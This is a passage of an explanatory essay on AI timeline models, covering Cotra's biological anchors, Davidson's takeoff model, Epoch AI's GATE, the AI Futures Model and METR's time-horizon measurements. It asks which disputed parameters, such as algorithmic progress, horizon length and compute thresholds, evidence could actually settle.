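# Can evidence settle the disputed parameters of AI timeline models?

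## How timeline models turn a forecast into separate numbers

An AI timeline model is a set of equations used to forecast when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. Forecasters are usually interested in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. That is too broad to date precisely, so they choose a narrower milestone that would probably come first, such as AI that can do all of an AI company's programming, and forecast when AI will reach it.

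The equations need numbers, called parameters, such as how fast computing power grows and how much of it the milestone requires. In several recent models, anyone can change the parameters on a public website and see how the forecast changes. If one person expects the milestone in 2028 and another in 2045, arguing about the dates won't get them far, because each date depends on a dozen opinions. If they both put their opinions into the same equations, they can find out which parameters cause the difference, and then ask whether anyone could measure them.

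### Four models

This line of models began in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that forecast transformative AI with "biological anchors". According to a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra split the forecast into two questions: how much computing power ("compute") it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and in what year a developer could afford that much, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Forecasters can estimate affordability by extending published trends. They have no such trend for the compute requirement, so Cotra derived several estimates of it from the human brain and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

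Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains the cost of training by the size of the model and the type of task. The type of task matters because an AI learns by trying, and a million tries at an hour-long task cost far more than a million tries at a one-second task. Cotra expressed this as the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether one change to a model helped. Nobody can calculate that number or read it off a trend, and according to Karnofsky the technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious. So Cotra's model already had a weakness that its successors share. It had decent data on how fast the inputs were growing, but relied on a judgment call about how far they had to grow.

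Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, followed in 2023 with the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson kept a compute requirement but replaced the single jump to the milestone with a gradual approach. AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks can already do some of the research that leads to better AI, so progress should speed up well before AI can do everything. How much it speeds up depends on how much more compute, adjusted for better algorithms, AI needs to go from a fifth of tasks to all of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users run the model online with their own parameters and summarizes 10,000 random draws of the parameter values. With Davidson's settings, the model originally gave a date of about 2040 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected,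 and with the newer figures the same equations give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) places this chain inside a model of the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, chips and research yield more capable AI, the AI takes over work, and the extra output pays for further investment. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how to divide output between investment and consumption. GATE's median settings give a date of 2034.

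The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, bases the requirement on time horizon instead of the brain. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures these horizons. The forecaster extends METR's trend until it reaches a horizon long enough for an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

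That is the end of the model's first stage, in which AI takes over coding. In the second stage, AI catches up with the best humans in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at interpreting the results. By the end of this stage, a company no longer needs human researchers. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and progress may go into runaway acceleration or fizzle out, depending on the parameters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that the second stage will probably end in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

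The AI Futures Model's makers say that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The estimate of how fast the time horizon grows uses METR's published measurements. The estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves is based on data more loosely. The forecasters inferred it from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. The time horizon that an Automated Coder needs is a guess, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

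The appendix to *GATE* shows the same mixture unusually clearly, because it gives a source for most of its defaults. For the computing power that a dollar buys, Epoch AI divided the speed of a common AI chip by its price of about $40,000 and got roughly 10^18 operations per year per dollar, which anyone can check. For the returns to hiring more software researchers, the best data Epoch AI could find came from Stockfish, a chess program, so the model uses a number about chess for AI in general. For the most that better algorithms could ever achieve, Epoch AI had three rough arguments. A calculation about image recognition suggested room for a 10-billion-fold improvement, a comparison with the brain suggested a trillionfold, and assuming the past decade's progress would repeat suggested 10,000-fold. Epoch AI calls this parameter "highly speculative" and allows values as low as 50 or as high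 as 100 million. The paper's table puts the default at 10,000, but the accompanying text puts it at 100,000.

### Effective compute

All four models combine training compute and algorithmic progress into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Suppose a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^26 arithmetic operations. Two years later it trains another with 4 × 10^26 operations, using new methods that reach any given level of performance with a third of the operations. With 2025 as the reference year, the new model's effective compute is 4 × 3 × 10^26, or 1.2 × 10^27. It should perform about as well as a model trained with the 2025 methods and 1.2 × 10^27 operations.

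The conversion lets a forecaster follow one quantity instead of two, but it also makes the forecast depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that differ a lot. The studies that *GATE* cites, from 2020 to 2024, found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, equivalent to algorithmic efficiency growing 1.7 to 2.5 times a year. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), starts from 5 times a year. Kwa also assumes that compute will grow 2.6 times a year for the next few years, so effective compute grows 13-fold annually and takes about 2.7 years to rise a thousandfold. With 1.7 in place of 5 and nothing else changed, the same rise would take about 4.6 years.

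Some of that spread may be real, because algorithms may be improving faster now. But some of it comes from the concept itself. A claim that a new method needs a third of the compute for "the same performance" depends on how performance is measured, and different measures give different answers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and adds that it looks increasingly doubtful that a single quantity of training compute determines what an AI can do. *GATE* lists a related weakness, which is that a single multiplier can't represent a new method that helps a great deal in a large training run and hardly at all in a small one.

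### A formula for research

Algorithms get better because people do research, and a timeline model needs a rule for how much research a company gets out of its staff and its chips. (Chips matter here as well as in training, since most ideas in AI need an experiment.) METR's model, which Kwa made by cutting the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters down to 8, uses the simplest rule available. Economists call it a Cobb-Douglas function:

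$$\text{output} = \text{labour}^a \times \text{compute}^b$$

The exponents measure how strongly output depends on each input. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, which both fit Kwa's ranges, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^0.2, or 1.15, and doubling compute multiplies it by 2^0.7, or 1.62. Doubling both multiplies output by 1.87, slightly less than 2, because the exponents add up to 0.9 rather than 1. A company that wanted to double its output by adding only researchers would need 32 times as many.

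In this formula, AI counts as a kind of labour. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the research tasks and does them so fast that they never delay the rest. The human researchers can then move to the remaining tasks, and the labour on each one grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Labour per remaining task doubles when half the tasks are automated and grows a hundredfold when 99% are. At a = 0.2, that hundredfold increase raises output about 2.5 times if compute stays the same.

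The rest of the model completes a feedback loop. Research output improves the algorithms, though each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Better algorithms and more chips both raise effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the tasks, along an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, steepens, and flattens near 100%. That frees more human labour for the remaining tasks, which increases research output again. Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research and development is 2032.

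Not everyone accepts the Cobb-Douglas form. It implies that enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other, but Lifland told Kwa that unlimited progress from unlimited compute and a fixed staff is implausible. The AI Futures Model therefore uses a formula that puts a ceiling on such progress.

### Changing one number at a time

The AI Futures Project has also published a forecast simple enough to work out by hand, which makes it easy to trace a disagreement about the date to particular inputs. It tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady pace until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20. The excess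 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

Each row below changes one of those inputs, to a value that the same post mentions, and keeps the other two.

| Input | Kokotajlo's median | Alternative | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in August 2026 | 2 | 1.04 | about May 2030 |
| Doubling time of the excess | 5 months | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
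| Uplift required | 20 | 32 | September 2028 |

If two people disagree about whether an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20 or 32, their forecasts differ by four months, while a disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today may put them two years apart.

An alternative of 1.04 is extreme (Kokotajlo regards it as something like a lower bound), and a milder one would move the date less. A ranking of parameters by their effect therefore partly reflects how unsure people are about each. A parameter's effect also depends on the values of the other parameters. With the 3.5-month doubling time, the low starting uplift delays the milestone by 16 months instead of 23.

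The ranking also holds only within one model. When Kwa varied the inputs of the eight-parameter model in turn, two accounted for most of the change in its forecast: how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how much more effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Labour's share of the exponents, a/(a + b), had little effect, because labour and compute both grow so quickly that their relative weights hardly matter. The AI Futures Model has an input that Kwa's model lacks, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. According to METR, changing this input alone can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

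The 21-year effect shows that the input matters, but not that anyone can find its value, so it isn't enough reason for researchers to measure this parameter first. Kwa suspects that nobody can determine the value, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

Some disagreements are about adjustments that forecasters make to a model's output. With Brendan Halstead's own inputs, the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Halstead thought this too confident, partly because of unknowns that no equation covers, and lowered it to 60%. Lifland likewise pushes the model's dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in it. These adjustments may well be wise, but measuring the model's parameters won't settle disagreements about them.

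### What it takes to settle a parameter

Everyone who estimates a parameter starts with a prior, the probability they give to each possible value before they see a given piece of evidence. Evidence settles a parameter when the data narrow it enough that informed people with different priors end up near the same value. Agreement alone is not enough, because people who borrow each other's guesses will tend to agree whether or not the guesses are good. For example, Kwa's date of 2032 fell close to some of the AI Futures Project's forecasts at the time, but Kwa describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around".

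Five questions help to tell whether evidence could settle a given parameter.

1. Can anyone observe it before the event it helps to predict?
2. Does its estimate depend on an assumed formula?
3. Is it mixed up with another parameter?
4. Is it partly a matter of definition?
5. Is the data public?

Timing comes first because a forecast is useless after the fact. We can observe the price of a chip today, but no company has yet reached the uplift at which it could do without its programmers, and observing that uplift once one does would be too late to help the forecast.

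Researchers could estimate the steepness of Kwa's S-shaped automation curve from several years of studies on how much work AI takes over. But Kwa chose the curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 100%. If automation follows a different path, for example one with a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, even a precise estimate of the steepness will give the wrong date for 99% automation.

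Mixing is the subtlest of these problems. *GATE* describes software research with two exponents, one for how much extra effort helps and one for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Past data mostly determine the ratio between them, which Epoch AI takes to be 1.25. An effort exponent of 0.4 and a difficulty exponent of 0.32 give that ratio, but so do 0.8 and 0.64. To get separate values, Epoch AI had to take the 0.4 from computer chess. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every observation while using quite different parameters, and their predictions can diverge as soon as conditions change.

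More data can't resolve a disagreement that comes from different definitions. If one person counts an AI as an Automated Coder when it can do the work alone at any cost, and another only when it is cheaper than the staff, they need different thresholds, and both can be right. Agreeing on a definition first would show whether they really disagree.

A handful of companies hold much of the best evidence on AI research. Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubles the speed of programmers is based partly on an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic and a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo may have weighed them well, but a sceptic can't redo the survey or check how Greenblatt reached his estimate, and so has little reason to give up a different prior.

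## How much training compute would transformative AI need?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model if researchers had only the methods of 2020, a few years to work out the details, and as much computing power as they liked. It uses six methods, whose central estimates run from 10^28 to 10^41, a range of thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For comparison, training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations.

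### The six anchors

Four of the six estimates, all except the lifetime and evolution anchors in the table below, come from the same formula:

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model needs to take in as much as a human does in one second (three or four words, for a language model). H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. The last term is the number of training samples the model needs, which grows with P, the number of adjustable connections in the neural network.

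Cotra put the human brain at about 10^15 operations per second and assumed that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution, so F is about 10^16. A 2020 neural network that performed that many operations per second would have had about 3 × 10^14 connections, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the network needs about 6.5 × 10^14 lessons, or about two per connection. If each lesson takes 8.8 hours (32,000 seconds), the product of the three terms is 2 × 10^35 operations. Cotra used a range of values for each term, and the median result was lower, at 3 × 10^34.

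| Anchor | What the estimate assumes | Median operations | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an allowance for worse methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network slightly larger than the brain, with lessons of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same computation per second, but only about as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes, and lessons of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
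| Medium horizon | The brain-sized network, with lessons of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain-sized network, with lessons of 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training matches the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even 10^41 operations would not be enough. This puts 35% of the weight on anchors that imply less compute than the medium-horizon one and 35% on higher requirements, so the overall median is close to the medium-horizon estimate.

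Some of these figures involve a lot of guesswork. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 operations per second by a billion seconds to get 10^24, then "somewhat arbitrarily" added three orders of magnitude because today's AI learns much less efficiently than children. A further adjustment brought the median to 10^28. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor had about the brain of a nematode worm, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time, each performing 10,000 operations per second, over 10^16 seconds. The probabilities involve even more guesswork. Cotra thought it 80% likely that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, but could see how someone else might say a third.

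### How long is a lesson?

The three neural-network anchors differ only in the horizon length, H. Required compute is proportional to H, so a horizon ten times as long requires ten times the compute. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible and called this the biggest source of uncertainty. The bottom of the short-horizon range and the top of the long-horizon range are nine orders of magnitude apart, and the medians are seven apart.

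Cotra's case for long lessons begins with how slowly AI learns. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was far less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. A transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as humans do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning rule that efficient by hand, so they would have to train a model to learn well. To tell whether a small change has improved its learning, they may have to watch it learn something substantial, which could take months. Natural selection worked on a similar timescale, since an animal's ability to learn affected its reproduction over months or years.

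Cotra listed several ways around this. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for finishing homework. Models can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota played well in games of about 20 minutes though its horizon was only two minutes, largely because its quick combat made up for mediocre strategy.

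Most training would mix lessons of different lengths, and the effective horizon then depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's toy models, a fixed share of the data goes to one-second lessons, the same share of what is left goes to lessons ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

Six years on, companies still begin by training a model to predict text, where feedback on each guess is immediate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a second stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Models trained this way can now do work that takes people days. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving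 rapidly* (2026) that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

This is decent evidence against the long-horizon anchor. If AI could learn day-long work only from very long training tasks, learning it should have taken much more compute than it did. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training on short tasks carries over to longer ones. It describes recent models that keep improving as they receive more compute per task, even beyond the most they ever used on a task in training.

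But the 27 hours describe the tasks a finished model can do, not H, which is how much experience it takes to improve the model during training. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, treats the short-horizon anchor as refuted because AI can already do most tasks that take humans seconds and isn't transformative yet. This doesn't refute the anchor, because a model that learned entirely from feedback every few seconds might be able to do tasks of any length, and might fail to be transformative only because it is too small. If anything, success on long tasks after training mostly on quick feedback makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

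Outsiders also don't know how long the lessons in reinforcement learning are, or what fraction of training they make up. If companies have moved to lessons that last for hours, today's models are evidence for the medium-horizon anchor instead. None of this shows which horizon would be enough for the abilities that models still lack, such as learning an unfamiliar job over several months, and those may be the ones that need long lessons.

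### Failure rules out only the low end

If a model turns out not to be transformative, the requirement is probably higher than the compute used to train it. The failure doesn't show how much higher, because a run of 10^30 would fall short whether the requirement was 10^32 or 10^41.

Cotra built this one-sided test into the 2020 estimate. The most expensive training run of 2019 used about 10^23 operations to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. If less compute than that were enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have trained one already, so Cotra gave requirements below 10^23 a probability of zero. Cotra also reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27, because companies could have afforded runs of that size but hadn't clearly tried, and left requirements above 10^27 unchanged. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime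 anchor's distribution, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and very little of the others.

We can repeat the test with today's models, using invented round numbers for illustration. Suppose someone's prior for the requirement, counted in powers of ten, is a bell curve with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 4, roughly the centre and width of Cotra's. Suppose also that the largest run so far used 10^26 operations, and that methods have become six times as efficient every year for six years. That run then equals about 10^30.7 operations with the methods of 2020. Ruling out everything below that level removes 14% of the probability and raises the median from 35 to about 35.7.

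So an increase in effective compute of nearly eight orders of magnitude since GPT-3 moves the median by less than one. It also does little to reconcile people who disagree. If one person starts with a mean of 33 and another with 37, both with a standard deviation of 4, the test moves their medians to 34.4 and 37.3, which narrows the gap between them from four orders of magnitude to just under three.

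Although the test raises the estimated compute requirement, transformative AI can still look closer than it did in 2020. In the illustration, the leading model was twelve orders of magnitude short of the median requirement in 2020 and is now five short. That transformative AI hasn't arrived yet is slight evidence against short timelines, but the progress that made the test possible is much stronger evidence for them.

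### Near misses

Looking at what the models can do would be more informative. Someone who thinks the requirement is 10^32 should expect a model at 10^30.7 to be impressive already, while someone who thinks it is 10^41 should expect the same model to be weak, because it has had only about one 20-billionth of the training it needs.

Cotra used a test of this kind on the genome anchor. Mice and humans have genomes of almost the same size, so if genome size determined how many training examples a model needs, it would be quite cheap to train a model to learn like a mouse. Cotra estimated that a model able to pick up a new video game within an hour or so would cost about $2 million to train if the anchor were right, and about $200 million under the ordinary relation between network size and data. Nobody had produced such a model. Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor,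 even though the training requirement for transformative AI would be billions of times larger than the one tested.

Success can be just as informative, and unlike non-arrival it can lower the estimate. To continue the invented example, suppose a model at 10^30.7 is four times as likely to do day-long software work if the requirement is below 10^35 as if it is above. Observing such work would then lower the median from 35.7 to about 33.8, so even a fairly modest factor of four would more than reverse the effect of six years without transformative AI.

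Nobody can measure the factor of four. Someone who thinks software engineering is most of what an AI needs to transform the world might use a factor of 20. A sceptic might use a factor close to 1, on the grounds that METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which AI was always going to master first. Both would be looking at the same results. Cotra's comparisons with animals don't help much here, because today's models are so unlike animals. By Cotra's reckoning, the models of 2020 should have been less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. This was hard to check even then, because bees can't do the writing tasks that language models do.

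### How much is a 2026 operation worth in 2020?

Both illustrations used 10^30.7, which is uncertain. Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 methods, so we have to convert a current run into effective compute with 2020 as the reference year. Small differences in the annual rate of algorithmic progress compound over those six years. The table converts a run of 10^26 operations at three rates and shows how each rate would change the bell curve with mean 35.

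| Efficiency gain per year | Equivalent in 2020 methods | Share of the prior ruled out | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10^28.9 | 6% | 35.3 |
| 6 times | 10^30.7 | 14% | 35.7 |
| 10 times | 10^32 | 23% | 36.2 |

The middle row uses the central estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to measure progress over many years, which is hard because most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F (here the total number of operations) in a simple way:

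$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but use the same algorithms and data. Three families were suitable, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

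The estimate of algorithmic progress depends on those twelve LLaMA models. If k is small, compute adds little to capability, so more of the improvement must come from algorithms. The first two LLaMA families imply algorithmic gains of about 5 and 4 times a year, but LLaMA 3.1 implies 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it, and their full range is 1 to 50 times a year. Compounded over six years, that range would make a 10^26 run equivalent to anywhere from 10^26 to 10^36 in 2020 terms. The low end is below every anchor in Cotra's table, while the high end is above four of the six medians.

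Another weakness, which *GATE* acknowledges, is that some methods help large runs far more than small ones. Ho and colleagues assumed that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and had too little data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025). An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations of that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to under a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

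Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of such an innovation. It might save only 10% or so at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. How efficient is it at 10^35, where Cotra's median lies? We can extrapolate, but nobody can run the experiment. Scale-dependent gains also blur the line between compute and algorithms, because some of what looks like research progress is an old idea paying off in a bigger run. If companies stopped building bigger runs, that part of the progress would stop too. (This also complicates estimates of the returns to automated research.)

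Kaplan, who works at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. This suggests that outsiders who combined those estimates with Claude's benchmark scores underestimated how much algorithms had contributed.

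Anthropic's 10^26 FLOP figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), but a reply to that post points out that the figure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones could have used more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). If so, the number of 2020 operations that one 2026 operation can replace differs from company to company.

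Companies could narrow this uncertainty considerably. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has fallen over time. If they also published the compute behind each loss figure, outsiders could work out how fast pretraining has become more efficient at the scale that matters. Outsiders still wouldn't learn much about reinforcement learning because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't depend on it.

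Even perfect data on efficiency would not settle the horizon, meaning the length of the lessons a model trains on, because better algorithms and shorter lessons can explain the same result. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations can do 27-hour tasks. If it learned from 27-hour lessons, Cotra's formula with 2020 methods implies that this much compute would train a network of only about a billion connections, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Shorter lessons could explain the gap, but so could better methods. If methods have improved sixfold every year, the same compute could train a network of about 450 billion connections on 27-hour lessons. Both explanations fit the facts, but they imply different amounts of compute for month-long lessons.

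### Which inputs proved wrong?

Cotra's median of about 2050 looked too late within a few years, and by August 2022 Cotra had moved it to 2040, according to an analysis Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. In the same year the institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters" chosen for their record on other questions, forecast chip prices, training budgets and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's model gave a 35% chance that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2070 when run with the superforecasters' numbers, compared with 46% by 2050 with Cotra's own. Even the inputs with good data behind them were hard to predict. Some of the tournament's forecasts were already off by 2023, although they came two years after Cotra's and covered nearer dates.

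Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to the rate of algorithmic progress. Citing a comparison by John Crox, it reports that Cotra and Tom Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated 10.7 times. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. They didn't account for companies lengthening training runs, which made a modest difference. But they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 3 times.

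Cotra warned that this input had received the least research of the model's four main components. The main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on a narrow, well-defined task, and used halving times of 2 to 3.5 years. Over six years, a two-year halving time makes algorithms 8 times as efficient, while Epoch AI's figure of 3 times a year makes them 729 times as efficient. Cotra also limited the total gain by 2100, to a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. If Epoch AI's figure is right, the field achieved most of that gain in six years.

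GPT-3 was about twelve orders of magnitude short of 10^35. Closing that gap takes nearly 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, and less than 12 at 10.7 times. The retrospective concludes that the choice of anchor hardly mattered by comparison, because the high and low ones cancel out and the middle one alone gives almost the same date. This holds for the median, as one would expect when probability is split evenly on either side of the medium-horizon anchor. But the choice does matter for someone who believes in one of the other anchors, because the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is almost seven years even at the faster rate.

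Astral Codex Ten says the anchors have held up well and fit both how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. But the remaining distance is itself an estimate. Spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency leave records, so six years were enough to reveal errors in their projected growth rates. The compute requirement can't be observed until someone meets it. Retrospectives therefore found mistakes in the growth rates because those were the only inputs they could check. The anchors haven't failed a test, but they have hardly been tested, apart from the one-sided test.

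Some critics had objected to more than the values. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra used single values instead of ranges for important inputs such as algorithmic progress, which made the forecast too confident. According to the retrospective, the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, expected a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant and could not be represented as a multiplier on old methods. Astral Codex Ten says that no such shift has happened, and that the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, are too small a change to count. Ho and colleagues, however, call them a "paradigm shift", and found that capabilities began to improve nearly twice as fast around that time.

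Reasoning models make a training requirement harder to define. They get better results by using more compute while they work, so a model that isn't transformative with a little of this compute might be with a lot. Cotra's formula counts only the operations used in training. Perhaps the training compute needed for transformative AI isn't a single amount but depends on how much compute the model uses while it works.

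Karnofsky argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors can limit the range of plausible dates even if they can't pick one out. The evolution anchor suits this purpose best, because the computation needed to repeat all of animal evolution sounds like more than enough. Cotra thought it 90% likely that this amount or less would do. There is a reasonable case for this, since AI has matched animals at tasks such as recognising objects with vastly less computation than evolution used. But 10^41 operations is a very loose bound, and how soon anyone could reach it depends on algorithmic progress.

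### From brains to capability trends

The AI Futures Model replaced the brain anchors with the trend in time horizon. The main advantage is that forecasters get evidence before transformative AI arrives. They can see that a model with a 27-hour horizon is further along than one with a one-hour horizon, whereas from a model trained with 10^26 operations they learn only that this much compute was not enough. They can also notice within a year or so if the trend bends.

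It also makes algorithmic progress less of a problem. The AI Futures Model still uses effective compute to project capability growth, but it doesn't have to convert a compute requirement stated in terms of 2020 methods. If forecasters overestimate how fast algorithms have been improving, they will also overestimate how much effective compute it took to lengthen the time horizon in the past. These two errors cancel and leave the forecast unchanged as long as compute and algorithms keep growing at their past rates. They stop cancelling if growth changes, for example because budgets level off or AI speeds up the research.

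The new method still requires guessing a threshold. Cotra had to guess how many operations would be enough, and the AI Futures Project has to guess how long a task would be enough. Astral Codex Ten gives the project's guess as between a few weeks and a few months, and adds that the equivalent on METR's scale might be quite different. That range is much narrower than thirteen orders of magnitude, and it concerns something people can at least picture, but it is still a guess about a threshold that no AI has reached.

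## How long a task must AI master, and how fast is that length growing?

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive by extending METR's time horizon trend until AI can do long enough tasks. METR provides the present horizon and its growth so far, but the forecasters must estimate for themselves how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs and whether each doubling on the way there will be easier or harder than the last.

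### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. The task suite it used for most of 2026 contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. A typical task gets about four attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR had no usable timing for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

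An AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The formula gives 0.8 when t equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated h at about 12 hours. A β of 0.6 roughly matches that model's curve and gives an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours, about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

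METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how long tasks take humans. AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The human baseline resembles a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than someone who already knows the project. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length.

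METR also requires that the later work in a long task depend on the earlier work, as when each fix to a complicated program exposes a new fault. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share them out and finish in an hour.

The time horizon describes what a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's effective horizon length describes the feedback a model learns from in training.

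### From seven months to 3.6

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the metric and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. They wrote that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend continued and carried over to real work.

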